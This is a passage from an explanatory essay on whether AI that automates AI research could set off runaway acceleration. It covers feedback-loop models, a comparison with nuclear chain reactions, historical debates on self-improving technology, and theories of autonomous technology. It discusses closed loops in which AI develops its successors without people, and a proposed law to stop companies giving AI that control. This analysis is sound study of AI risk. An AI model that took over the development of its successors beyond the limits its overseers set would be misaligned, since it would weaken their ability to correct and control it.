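| None | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Burtsev chose these strengths to show different kinds of behaviour, and nobody has measured the real ones, so the dates are not forecasts. The pattern is more interesting. Even the weakest feedback, which never comes near the threshold, brings ASI forward by 22 years. When the strength is 3, the reproduction number barely passes 1 and drops back below it well before AGI, yet ASI arrives 71 years early. In every run the number eventually falls below 1, because hardening increases without limit as AI approaches the end of the paradigm. (A new paradigm would move that end further away and could start another episode.)

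The results of these runs change smoothly with the strength of the feedback, so a loop that peaked at 0.99 would look almost the same as the one that peaked at 1.06. The dates seem to depend on how strong the feedback is and for how long, and the value 1 has no special effect on them. This counts a little against the idea that the threshold of 1 is the tipping point.

### The comparison with a nuclear chain reaction

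"Criticality" is a term from nuclear physics. A chain reaction, like the one in Yudkowsky's example of the first reactor, grows if each fission (the splitting of an atom) causes more than one other on average, and dies out if it causes less than one. Ord calls the time an AI loop takes to go round its "generation time", a term that comes from the study of chain reactions, epidemics and population growth.

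The comparison also applies to groups of laboratories. Two pieces of uranium, each too small to sustain a chain reaction, can sustain one when pushed together. Suppose that two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work and gain another 0.4 from the other's published results and shared tools. Together they have a reproduction number of 1.1, although neither would reach 1 alone. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, three developers who exchange ideas freely get from AGI to ASI in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 years for three secretive ones, even though he gives the open group 20 per cent less research effort. If real laboratories learn this much from one another, the industry could pass the threshold before any single company did.

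However, the comparison fails below the threshold. A reactor's chain reaction dies out there if nothing else supplies neutrons, but AI research continues because people and new hardware keep pushing it forward. A reactor containing a separate neutron source is a closer match. If each fission causes an average of 0.9 more, the reaction multiplies the neutrons from that source about tenfold without sustaining itself. Human researchers are rather like the source, and AI can multiply their work many times over even if the loop cannot run without them.

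Another difference is that one fission uses up a negligible part of the fuel and leaves the rest just as easy to split, whereas a discovery can only be made once. Engineers can calculate how a reactor's multiplication changes as its fuel heats up and runs down, but nobody can yet calculate how quickly the remaining problems in AI research will get harder.

Whether a reactor is critical also doesn't depend on the units used, whereas claims about AI depend on the scale, as Chalmers found with intelligence. In Ord's example, computer chess has improved roughly steadily on the Elo scale, which is used to rate players. But Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, and on that measure the same progress is exponential.

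### Closing the loop without acceleration, and acceleration without closing it

If the strength of the feedback is what matters, a closed loop may or may not accelerate, and the same is true of a loop that still needs people. The Jones model can produce all four cases.

A closed loop with λ at 0.7 and β at 0.5 has a growth exponent of 1.2 and accelerates until something changes those numbers. If β is 0.9, the exponent is 0.8 and each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the last. Progress might still be dramatic for a while, because a company that closes its loop may suddenly have far more researchers than before. If the first doubling takes a month, the 1,024-fold gain takes about 20 months. That would count as an intelligence explosion by Chan and colleagues' definition if gains in capability kept pace, but it would not be self-sustaining acceleration.

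Now suppose people do 1 per cent of the work and AI does the rest, with λ at 0.7 and β at 0.5 as before, and a speed-up counts as extra labour. By Amdahl's law, the human step weakens the feedback more as AI gets faster. When AI is 20 times as fast as people, the exponent is 1.08, and progress accelerates with people still in the loop. When AI is 1,000 times as fast, the exponent is 0.56, and progress slows. Progress switches from accelerating to slowing when AI is about 40 times as fast as people. Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculate that present AI development is a partly human loop that is not yet accelerating by itself. They estimate that each point of capability raises research productivity by about 9 per cent, while the threshold for such acceleration in their model is 15 per cent.

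A partly human loop can therefore accelerate for a while, but it can keep accelerating only if the human share keeps shrinking. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* works out how fast that share must shrink. In its model, the human share approaches zero without reaching it, and acceleration continues indefinitely if each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles two quantities. The first is the amount of AI labour that the hardware supplies. The second is the ceiling set by the remaining human tasks, which is the most research that could get done if AI labour were free.

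The ceiling depends on how well other work can replace the human tasks. If nothing can replace them, halving their share doubles the ceiling. Under the paper's central assumption about substitution, halving the share raises the ceiling about sixfold, so the human share can shrink quite slowly without limiting the loop. Meeting one condition does not make up for failing the other. If efficiency rises quickly while the human share barely falls, the human tasks eventually limit the pace of research. If AI takes over more tasks but runs no more efficiently, the company has to spread the same hardware over more work, and the number of AI researchers never grows.

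### Why closing the loop may still matter

Someone who thinks closure is the tipping point can accept most of this and reply that, as Chan and colleagues argue, the feedback gets stronger as AI takes over more of the research. In the two-condition model, full automation removes the ceiling, and the only remaining condition is that AI labour grows fast enough.

The reply seems right, but how much it matters depends on how fast AI is when the last human step disappears. In the example with 1 per cent of the work left to people, if AI is 20 times as fast as they are, closing the loop raises the exponent from 1.08 to 1.2, so the loop was already accelerating. If AI is 1,000 times as fast, the exponent rises from 0.56 to 1.2, and a process that was slowing down starts to speed up. To start that acceleration with people still involved, the company would have to cut their share of the work below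 about 0.04 per cent, or roughly one hour in every 2,500. But if β is 0.9, the exponent of the closed loop is 0.8 whatever the speed of AI, and removing the last person cannot make the acceleration self-sustaining.

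## The view that the loop is ordinary technological progress

People have used technology to make better technology for thousands of years, and some writers see AI that improves AI as one more example. They mostly accept that this feedback exists and speeds up research. But earlier technologies also contributed to their own improvement without causing runaway progress, and these writers expect the same of AI.

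### Weak and strong recursion

In November 2026 Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy who now works at OpenAI, distinguished weak recursion from strong recursion. Recursion is weak when a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself. Iron Age smiths used iron to make more iron, railways carried the materials for new track, and programmers write software with software. Ball considers this the normal pattern in history. AI has followed it too. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, points out in Mint's *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next.

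Recursion is strong when a technology plans and develops its successor by itself. Ball knows of no historical case. Even people don't qualify, because although each generation hands down more knowledge than it received, it does not design its children's brains.

Ball thinks the present loop is ordinary technological progress, but that a closed loop would not be. He grants that strong recursion would be new, and he wants laws to stop companies from handing AI control over the development of its successors. But he opposes a ban on using AI as an input to AI research, a practice his employer follows on a large scale. He reads METR's study of Anthropic as evidence of weak recursion only.

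However, "weak" recursion covers a very wide range of feedback. Suppose that iron tools make up 5 per cent of the cost of making iron, and a new furnace makes iron 1 per cent cheaper. The tools then cost 1 per cent less, which makes iron another 0.05 per cent cheaper. Later rounds add almost nothing, so the total gain is about 1.05 per cent. If iron made up half the cost of its own production, the total would be 2 per cent, and if it made up nine-tenths, the total would be 10 per cent. All of these loops count as weak recursion as long as people plan the work. Ball acknowledges that weak recursion could soon make AI improve faster than it ever has, so we can learn from his distinction who is in charge of the process, but very little about its speed.

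It may also be hard to say when one kind turns into the other. In Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at Oxford, says that responsibility may pass to AI so gradually that there is never an obvious last model built by people.

### A loop that is real but too weak

Ramez Naam, a technology forecaster and novelist, has doubted for years that machines designing machines would be a radical change. According to Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines*, Naam argued that we already use our latest technology to design the next. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) makes the stronger claim that even a fully autonomous loop need not lead to runaway improvement. He estimates from the best current data that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

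Naam argues that AI research needs exponentially growing resources to keep up its pace, because ideas get harder to find. Better AI may then be necessary just to stay on the existing trend. If a company's AI doubles what its researchers get done while the remaining problems become twice as hard, the company improves its models no faster than before. The loop would then take the place of adding staff and hardware. Naam also argues that benchmarks exaggerate how well AI does at real research, citing OpenAI's data on its own research tasks.

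His estimate is far less favorable to the loop than the rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, in which the feedback would need to be only about 1.7 times as strong. Neither number deserves much weight, since two calculations that disagree this much probably reflect the data more than the loop.

Naam admits that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. He still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology. Noah Smith, the economics writer who published the essay, is agnostic about the argument and doubts that it matters much in practice. He expects AI in 2040 to look godlike with or without an explosion.

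### Many small innovations

The economist Robin Hanson made a more historical case in late 2008, when he and Yudkowsky debated on a blog whether one AI could rapidly improve itself and overtake the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Hanson argues that when people use tools to improve other tools, a whole set of tools may improve very quickly if the cycles are short and each tool helps the next a great deal, but these "storms" usually run out soon. He counts at most three in human history that substantially changed the world economy's growth rate.

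Hanson's test case is Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that a team should use computers to build better tools for building tools. In 1968 his group demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. Few people have had a better start on a self-improving technology. Yet the group lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up, and its tools do not seem to have made it radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson concludes that a few key insights are rarely enough, because most tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

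Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop lacked "recursivity", his term for how quickly a competitor's output becomes part of its own resources or structure. A mouse saves an inventor some time but does not change the inventor's brain. Hanson was not sure he understood the concept, and did not see why AI systems would build on their own successes more than human teams with good tools would.

He has kept to this position. His later essay *How Different AGI Software* describes most software innovation as coming in many small lumps, made with tools that many teams share. In *What are reasonable AI fears*, from 2023, he objects that the feared AI would have to find a method of self-improvement that is far faster than any before it and works across a very wide range of tasks and many orders of magnitude. He told AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, that examples of big, lumpy innovations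 could change his mind.

Events since 2008 have given each side some support. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review of the debate's predictions about fifteen years later, judges that Hanson probably did a little better. Yudkowsky had underrated how much progress would come from running old methods on far more hardware. But Hanson had admired Cyc, a project to write down common knowledge by hand, and several commenters thought that general systems trained on huge amounts of data did not fit his view well. The commenters also disagreed about whether recent progress had come from many small insights or a few big ones. The four modest changes that made ZGCM-1 about four times faster to train look like the small insights Hanson expected.

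Progress in small lumps is good evidence against a single brilliant machine taking over from a basement, but weaker evidence against the loop that Chan and colleagues describe, in which one company runs millions of AI researchers. Those researchers could look for thousands of small insights, and the company would not have to share them. Anthropic has already had parts of METR's report on its research redacted because the details might help competitors.

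### Intelligence and its surroundings

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that intelligence depends not only on the brain but also on the body, upbringing and, above all, civilisation, which supplies language, books and tools. A gifted child who grew up without any of these would not invent calculus. On this view, improving the brain alone would achieve little, because a person's surroundings would soon limit what they could do. Chollet added that science already improves its own tools, yet its progress has not become explosive.

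The success of language models since then fits Chollet's premise rather well, as they learned most of what they know from human writing. But it fits his conclusion less well, because a company can now give a model a large part of civilisation's written knowledge in one training run, then supply thousands of copies with the same software tools. The brain also matters, since a chimpanzee raised in a human family does not become a scientist. Chollet's argument still applies to surroundings that are harder to copy, such as factories and laboratories. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, similarly told Live Science that a system cannot recursively improve itself without better hardware and exhaustive testing in the real world.

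This makes it hard to say what is improving. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" in self-improvement is, and argues that our understanding of a system depends on where we draw its boundary. If the self is a model, it has never improved itself without hardware, electricity and money. If it is a company such as Anthropic, which was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion when it sold shares to the public that November, then the loop includes the investors who pay for the next round. But it is ordinary for a company to use its products to make better ones, as chip makers have done for decades.

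Salvaggio also compares a fully closed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until the sound breaks down into noise. He argues that agents copied from one model tend to converge on the same tasks, and that recursion needs varied input to produce anything new. This strengthens Hanson's case a little, because a million copies may find far fewer small insights than a million different people. The comparison works less well if the agents run experiments, since the results give the model new information.

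### When more people meant more ideas

A loop that includes the whole economy has accelerated before, for most of human history. Michael Kremer modelled it in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), where more people have more ideas and better technology feeds more people. Ideas are especially powerful here because using one does not use it up. Inventing a better plough takes the same effort whether a thousand farmers use it or a million.

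A simple version of the model needs three assumptions. Let *A* be the level of technology, *N* the population and *Y* total output. Land is fixed, so extra workers add less and less:

Y = A × N^½

(Kremer leaves the exponent open, and one half is only for illustration.) Next, population grows whenever people have more than they need to survive, and stops when income per person, Y/N, has fallen back to that level. Technology that is 1 per cent better can then support about 2 per cent more people, so *N* is proportional to *A*². Finally, each person has the same small chance of a useful idea, which makes the growth rate of technology proportional to the number of people:

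Ȧ/A = g × N

Here *g* is each person's contribution. Because population grows twice as fast as technology in percentage terms, its growth rate is 2 × *g* × *N*. Doubling the population therefore doubles its growth rate, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500 and the one after that 250, and the population reaches infinity after 2,000 years. This is singular growth, with a growth exponent of 2 for population.

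Kremer found that population indeed grew faster as it got larger, over most of the period from a million years BC. Prehistoric population figures are educated guesses, so he also compared regions that rising seas cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. By about 1500 the largest, Eurasia and Africa together, had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. The model predicts this order, though the regions also differ in other ways, such as which plants and animals people could domesticate.

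The acceleration ended in the twentieth century. World population took about 123 years to grow from one billion to two, and only 47 to grow from two to four. If the trend had continued, the next doubling would have taken about 24 years, but it took 48. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot extended the older trend in a paper titled *Doomsday*. Their curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, but the actual population in 2026 is about 8.3 billion.

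People kept finding ideas that improved technology, but as they grew richer they began to have fewer children. Kremer allowed for this by letting population growth fall once incomes are high enough. Output kept rising, but it went into higher incomes and no longer into a proportionately larger population. Better technology therefore no longer led to the extra inventors who had made each improvement come sooner.

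### The reply about human labour

Kremer's loop is an awkward precedent for the view that AI will be ordinary. It shows that a loop can weaken without anybody intending it. But growth sped up for as long as output could produce more researchers, and a closed loop in AI development would restore that link. Money would buy hardware, the hardware would run AI researchers, and their ideas would make the next researchers better or cheaper.

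Iron and railways made workers more productive, but a better railway did not produce more railway engineers, so human labour limited these loops. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, gave a related reason to expect AI to be different when he told Mint that it works so much faster than people that research speeds up as AI does more of it. Ball seems to accept at least part of this. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026), he expected the leading companies' effective workforces to grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, with AI making up nearly all of them.

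One response is that people still do much of the work outside the laboratory. Trammell, in *What (and how far off) is self-replicating capital?*, proposes a way to measure how much. He traces the money spent on a machine back through its supply chain and calculates what share goes to owners of capital rather than workers. Suppose a robot costs $100, of which $30 goes to the robot maker's owners, $20 to its staff and $50 to a supplier of parts. If the supplier keeps $20 and pays $30 in wages, capital receives $50, or half. If capital's share were 100 per cent, nobody would need to work anywhere in the chain, and machines could reproduce without us. For computers and electronics in the United States, the share is about 40 per cent, excluding taxes, and has hardly changed over the years.

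That is far from a closed industrial loop. The measure is less informative about a loop that improves software on existing hardware, which could close while people still ran every chip factory. It also counts profits as income from capital, so it could rise because a chip maker raised its prices, with no change in how much work machines do.

To answer the reply about labour, someone who holds this view has to show either that AI research will keep needing something from people that AI cannot supply, or that the feedback will stay too weak even when AI supplies all the labour. Listing earlier technologies that helped to make themselves is not enough. A post from Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, argues that the burden of proof lies with those who predict an explosion, since designing machines may bring diminishing returns, much as chess does. That seems a fair objection to Good's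 "unquestionably", but it does not show that returns will diminish fast enough to cancel out a workforce that grows with every improvement. The history of iron and railways cannot settle that either, because their workforces never grew in this way.

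## What it has meant to say that technology evolves by itself

Since at least 1863, writers have claimed that technology develops by itself, though most of them knew that people were doing the work. The idea is usually called "autonomous technology", but the term covers several claims. One is that nobody steers the process, however many people take part in it. Another is that new technologies descend from earlier ones, somewhat as species do. The oldest concerns machines that reproduce. Each claim needs different evidence, so a reader can accept one and reject the others.

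### People at work and nobody steering

*The Technological Society* (Ellul, 1964), first published in French in 1954, gives the bleakest account. Jacques Ellul, who taught history and sociology at Bordeaux, used "technique" to mean both machines and any standardised procedure for finding the one best way to get a result. Assembly lines, propaganda, vocational guidance and the training of athletes are all technique in this sense.

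Ellul's argument depends mostly on efficiency. Suppose a hospital finds that one way of scheduling operations gets through twelve patients a day and another gets through ten. A manager who prefers the slower one, perhaps because the nurses and patients like it better, now has to justify treating two fewer patients a day, while a manager who picks the faster one doesn't have to justify anything. Ellul thinks this isn't a real choice, and that the same thing happens in every factory and ministry that measures its results. He concludes that it is "vanity" to pretend that anyone can check or guide the technical world.

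He did not expect better goals to help. He thought that as the means became more powerful, people stopped asking what they were for. If technicians looked for new goals, they would measure human needs and leave out whatever they could not express in numbers.

Winner (1977) points out in *Autonomous Technology* that Ellul insists people still desire, think and decide at every step, and that technique advances only by satisfying social needs. But Ellul claims that technique has shaped people's wishes so thoroughly that those wishes no longer change its course. This makes the theory awkward to test, because if people welcome a new method, Ellul can say that technique formed their taste for it, and if they resist, he can say that they will give in later.

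His last chapter, though, contains something close to a test. In 1960 a Paris weekly published predictions for the year 2000 by American and Russian scientists, some of whom, Ellul stressed, had won Nobel Prizes. They expected completely synthetic food and machines that would send knowledge straight into the nervous system. They also expected governments to forbid natural reproduction and use artificial insemination to breed from the best human types. The first two proved harder than the scientists thought. The third is better evidence, because doctors already knew how to do it. Hardly anyone wanted it and no country did it, so people's wishes evidently still mattered in that case.

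### Drift and reverse adaptation

Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, took Ellul seriously but described a less orderly process, which he suggested calling "technological drift". Many technologies, each developed for narrow reasons, affect one another in ways that no person or institution foresees.

His best example comes from the anthropologist Pertti Pelto, who studied the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in northern Finland. In the 1960s they replaced their dog sleds and skis with snowmobiles. A single fast roundup could now collect the whole herd, so the herders no longer spent the winter close to their animals. The tame reindeer went wild, and then only groups of snowmobiles could catch them. The herds shrank, possibly because the chases were hard on pregnant females. The machines also cost money to buy and run, so many families sold animals to pay for them and eventually gave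 up herding. A community of near equals very quickly became unequal. Nobody had chosen this outcome when they bought their snowmobiles.

Winner also describes "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their ends to suit the means they have. American schools used multiple-choice tests to find out how well pupils were learning. The tests could not measure writing, and an official at the testing organisation reported that teachers had said schools would not value writing unless the tests required it. The tests had begun to determine what was taught. Similarly, people who want to get around come to want a car, and then need to maintain the roads and everything else that cars depend on.

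Winner says that somebody is driving the car, but that the relationship between driver and car is not what we usually assume. According to The Frailest Thing's *Reframing Technocracy*, he wanted to replace the question "Who governs?" with "What governs?", and to ask whether certain requirements prevail no matter who holds power.

If very different governments or companies take over the same technology and make the same decisions, their own aims probably matter little. But countries have made different decisions about nuclear power. France gets most of its electricity from reactors, while Germany closed its last ones in 2023, although both had the engineers and the money to continue. Winner's weaker claim is consistent with this, since countries that steer some technologies may still fail to steer others.

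### Who decides what counts as better

Ellul's argument requires a single most efficient method, but efficiency depends on what people count. The snowmobile was efficient if they counted hours per roundup, and much less so if they counted calves born or families still herding.

The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker made this point in a 1984 study of the bicycle. They argue that people in the 1870s did not agree on what the high-wheeled bicycle was, though we now tend to see it as a clumsy step towards the modern one. Athletic young men liked its speed and even its danger, while many women and older men saw a machine that threw its rider over the handlebars. Each group wanted a different improvement, so there was no single direction in which the bicycle could get better.

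The air-filled tyre shows how such disagreements end. John Dunlop introduced it in 1888 to reduce vibration, which racing cyclists did not consider a problem, and many people thought the fat tyres looked ridiculous. Then riders who used them began winning races. Racers adopted the tyre to solve a different problem, how to go faster, and the low-wheeled bicycle with air tyres gradually became the standard. Pinch and Bijker conclude that social groups decided what the bicycle was for, and that this design's technical superiority seems obvious only because of that decision.

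This is a good objection to the idea that efficiency alone determines which design succeeds. But the air tyre was faster, and no agreement among cyclists could have made the solid tyre win those races. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, Winner (1986) accepts that social and economic forces shape technology, but warns that this kind of explanation, taken literally, implies that technical things do not matter at all. The bicycle seems to support both sides, because people decided which races to hold and the tyres affected who won them.

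The historian Thomas Hughes, who studied the growth of electric power, took a middle position he called "technological momentum". While a system is young, inventors, investors and city councils can change it fairly easily. As it grows, it comes to include power stations, suppliers, regulations and thousands of people whose careers depend on it. Those people have reasons to keep it going, and society ends up adapting to the system more than the reverse.

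Hughes found an example in the German chemical industry. Before and during the First World War, engineers at the company BASF learned to make ammonia from hydrogen at high pressure. After the war, they looked for other uses for their costly equipment and rare skills. They turned to making methanol, and then to making petrol from coal. Their training and equipment, rather than the original purpose, explain this later work. Such a case is good evidence for momentum, whereas a large old system that people redirected quickly and cheaply would be evidence against it.

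If Hughes is right, people should intervene early, but Winner explains why they often don't. In the usual theory of democracy, people who share an interest organise to defend it, but they may not discover that a new technology affects their interests until it has harmed them. The Skolt families who lost their herds could hardly have campaigned against snowmobiles before the first one arrived. Winner calls acting only after the harm "barndoor closure", from the proverb about shutting the barn door after the horse has gone. He doubts that more research into the effects of technology would be enough to fix the problem.

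### New technologies from old ones

The economist W. Brian Arthur is more interested in where new technologies come from than in who controls them. In *The Nature of Technology* (2009), he argues that new technologies are always combinations of what already exists. *A New Classification of Technologies* (2017) explains that he sees the same pattern at every level, since the parts of a technology are themselves technologies made of smaller ones.

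Radio is an example. In 1912 engineers combined the triode, a kind of vacuum tube, with other parts to make an amplifier. The amplifier made possible the oscillator, which produces pure waves, and together they helped make possible a circuit that shifts a signal's frequency. With these parts, engineers could build the transmitters and receivers that led to broadcasting.

Arthur (2009), in *Does Technology Evolve?*, explains the evolution of technology by two mechanisms other than Darwin's. People recombine existing building blocks, and occasionally they harness a newly discovered phenomenon, which gives them new blocks to combine. Darwin's mechanism adds up many small changes in one line of descent. Choosing slightly better piston engines would not produce a jet engine, but someone who already has compressors and turbines can combine them to make one.

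In *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model*, Arthur and Polak (2004; journal version 2006) tested how technologies combine in an artificial world. The technologies in this world are logic circuits, which turn patterns of 0s and 1s into other patterns. Most experiments began with only one circuit, the NAND gate, which gives 0 if both its inputs are 1 and gives 1 otherwise. If both inputs receive the same signal, the gate turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1, which makes it a NOT circuit. With enough NAND gates, an engineer can build any logic circuit.

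At each step, the computer chose up to 12 components and wired them together at random. It compared the result with a list of useful functions, such as adding two numbers or checking whether they are equal. It kept a new circuit that came closer to one of these functions than any existing circuit, or that did the same job more efficiently. It could then use every circuit it kept as a component in later ones.

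After 250,000 steps, or about 20 hours, the runs had produced circuits that could add two 4-bit numbers (numbers with four binary digits) or compare them, though no single run produced all of these circuits. Little would happen for a long time, then a useful circuit would appear and several others would quickly follow. Better circuits made old ones obsolete, sometimes along with the parts that only the old ones had used.

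With a modified set-up, the computer even found a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers. Such a circuit has 16 inputs, which can form 65,536 patterns, and 9 outputs, which can give 512 different answers to each pattern. This allows 512 to the power of 65,536 possible functions, a number with more than 177,000 digits, and only one of those functions is addition. Random wiring would practically never find it from scratch. The computer found it because it had kept simpler adders and could build on them.

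### What the experimenters supplied

In *An Experiment in Evolution*, an excerpt from his book, Arthur says that nobody intervened after he and Polak pressed the return key. That is true, but they had already chosen the first component, the rule for keeping circuits and, most importantly, the list of needs.

The full list has 87 functions, counting each size separately. When the researchers cut it to 13 functions that help with addition, the computer found the 8-bit adder in fewer than 64,000 steps. With the broader list, some runs needed more than 675,000 steps to find even a 4-bit adder. When the researchers removed only the "full adder", which adds two bits and a carried digit, from the short list, the computer did not find a 2-bit adder in a million steps. Random functions of similar size were also poorer stepping stones than useful ones.

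The needs therefore guided the search towards addition. Arthur and Polak say that the inhabitants of their artificial world would ideally have generated the needs, but they left this out for simplicity. They also say in a note that technology creates itself only if we set aside the human activities that create it, which is a large exception. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) adds that their model combines finished devices, not ideas, and leaves out the exchange between science and technology. *Modelling the emergence of open-ended technological evolution* (Winters and Charbonneau, 2025) treats a society's needs, problems and goals as one half of the process, interacting with its technology.

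The experiment is good evidence that complicated designs can appear without a designer who understands them, so long as somebody supplies goals and a quick, reliable test. It is much weaker evidence about whether the goals would appear without people. Arthur and Polak note that technologies create some needs, as cars create a need for petrol stations, but that need still depends on people wanting to travel.

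It is hard to think of evidence against the claim that new technologies combine earlier ones. Almost any device has parts with a history, and Arthur allows for new phenomena when the parts are not enough. The claim is probably true, but it fits almost any technology, so we can learn little about control from it. Comparing the runs is more informative. The same simple circuits kept appearing, though in a different order, while the complicated ones often used different parts. Some complicated needs went unmet, and which ones varied from run to run. If real technology works like this, simple inventions may be close to inevitable once people need them, but later ones depend on accidents of history.

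### Tendencies of technology as a whole

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of the magazine *Wired*, goes further in *What Technology Wants* (2010). He calls the connected system of all technology the "technium" and argues that it has tendencies of its own, including towards greater complexity, diversity and specialisation. By "wants" he means these tendencies, not a conscious wish. He thinks the general form of many inventions is inevitable once the earlier steps are in place, though the details remain open.

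Much of his evidence is that different people often invent the same thing at about the same time. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, for example, filed papers for a telephone at the American patent office on the same day in 1876. This shows that neither man was essential. But both lived in a country that already had the telegraph, and they hoped to sell to much the same customers. We can learn from the coincidence what was likely in that society, but much less about societies with other needs.

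Societies that had no contact with one another make a better test. For centuries, people in ancient Mexico put wheels on small clay figures but, as far as anyone knows, never built carts, probably because they had no large animals to pull them. Kelly could fairly reply that draught animals were a missing step, but if every missing invention can be explained this way, his claim becomes very hard to refute.

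The trend towards complexity is also weaker evidence than it looks. Arthur and Polak's computer started with a single gate, so almost anything it added had to be more complicated. Human technology started with very simple things too, so some of it would have become more complex even without a general tendency towards complexity.

### Machines that need people to reproduce

Samuel Butler made the most literal version of the claim while living in New Zealand. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of early ideas about evolving machines, he obtained *On the Origin of Species* soon after arriving there. In June 1863 he published *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to the Christchurch newspaper *The Press*, under the name Cellarius.

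Butler's letter treats machines as a new kingdom of life. He traces their descent from the lever to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, an enormous steamship. He says that watches descend from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, and that clocks may one day die out as the early saurians did. In his account, usefulness to people determines which machines survive, as natural selection does among animals.

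People also handle the machines' reproduction by building them, as well as feeding and repairing them. Butler says that machines will depend on us entirely until they develop reproductive organs of their own. He observes that machines already help to make machines, but he thinks the day when two steam engines can produce offspring together is very remote.

Butler still predicts that machines will rule, because people also depend on them and spend a growing part of their lives looking after them. He calls for every machine to be destroyed, and adds that if this is impossible, we are already their slaves. Butler was at least partly joking, but his serious point is that a technology may need people in order to reproduce and still be very hard for a whole society to give up. Maize, for example, can hardly spread its seeds without farmers, and any one farmer can stop planting it, but a country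 that lives on maize cannot stop so easily.

Butler reworked the letter for his novel *Erewhon* (1872), in which the narrator translates a treatise on machines. The treatise's writer fears how rapidly machines are changing, rather than any existing machine, and wants people to stop this change while they still can. The people of Erewhon take his advice and destroy everything invented in the previous 271 years.

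The treatise also makes a bolder claim about reproduction. Butler grants that machines have only the "germ" of a reproductive system, but notes that few living things directly produce their own kind either. A butterfly lays an egg, which becomes a caterpillar and then a chrysalis before it becomes a butterfly. Red clover cannot reproduce without the bumblebee, yet nobody says that clover has no reproductive system, and people might help machines reproduce in the same way.

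The comparison leaves out design. A bee carries pollen, but the instructions for the next plant are in the seed, whereas the instructions for a steam engine were in drawings and in the heads of engineers, who changed them on purpose. To judge whether machines reproduce without us, we would therefore have to ask both whether they could keep making copies if people left and where the plan for the next generation comes from.

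These can come apart. In 1988 a program known as the Morris worm copied itself onto thousands of computers without anyone's help, and the plan was part of each copy. But it did not get better at anything, and it needed computers that people built and powered. A closed loop in AI development would produce new plans as well as copies, though it might still rely on people to make its chips. (Whether that would amount to evolution by natural selection is a further question.)

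### What a claim of inevitability needs

People who call technology autonomous often mean that some technology will arrive whatever anyone decides. That doesn't require machines to reproduce. People could be unable to stop developing the technology even if they did all the work themselves, and they could still be able to switch off machines that reproduced.

The fact that inventions combine existing parts gives the claim some support. Once those parts are widely available, many people can assemble them, so one inventor's refusal makes little difference. But this only shows that the invention is possible. Drift counts against inevitability. Winner describes innovations moving in many directions towards very uncertain destinations, and if nobody was steering the Skolts towards inequality, a few different purchases or rules might have led to a different outcome.

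Anyone who claims that a technology is inevitable has to hold something closer to Ellul's view, that somebody will always want the technology enough to build it and that those who object cannot prevent them. This view is about people and institutions, and it may be true of some technologies and not others. Repeated failures of restraint among people who mostly wanted restraint to succeed would support it, while lasting restraint among rivals who could all go ahead would weaken it. After scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, many countries banned human cloning, and nobody is known to have cloned a person since. This is only weak evidence against the view, however, because few people wanted human clones and nobody expected to win a war or a market with them.

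Believing that a technology is inevitable can also help bring it about. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who say that technology may not drive history, but that influential people's belief that it does has real consequences. Suppose two companies would both prefer to wait, but each is certain that the other will go ahead. Both then build the technology, and observers might conclude that nothing could have stopped them, even though an agreement to wait might have done so if each company could check that the other was complying.

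## Whether each gain pays for the next

A closed loop speeds up only if each improvement in AI adds enough research to make up for the next improvement being harder to find. No fully automated loop exists to observe, so researchers have studied how quickly ideas became harder to find in the past, looking first at other industries and then at AI software.

### What happened with computer chips

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, or how much each researcher achieves. Across a wide range of industries, products and firms, they found that the number of researchers was rising substantially while research productivity was falling sharply. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of computer chip density every two years. The industry kept this up for decades, but eventually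 needed more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. According to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), research productivity in semiconductors was falling by about 6.8 per cent a year.

This is weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion than people often take it to be. An 18-fold increase in researchers is just over four doublings, which take about 40 years at 6.8 per cent a year. Chip density doubles about 20 times in that period, or nearly five times for each doubling of researchers. If denser chips had brought in new chip designers in proportion, progress would have accelerated dramatically. It didn't, because companies still had to find and train the designers.

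### How to estimate the returns

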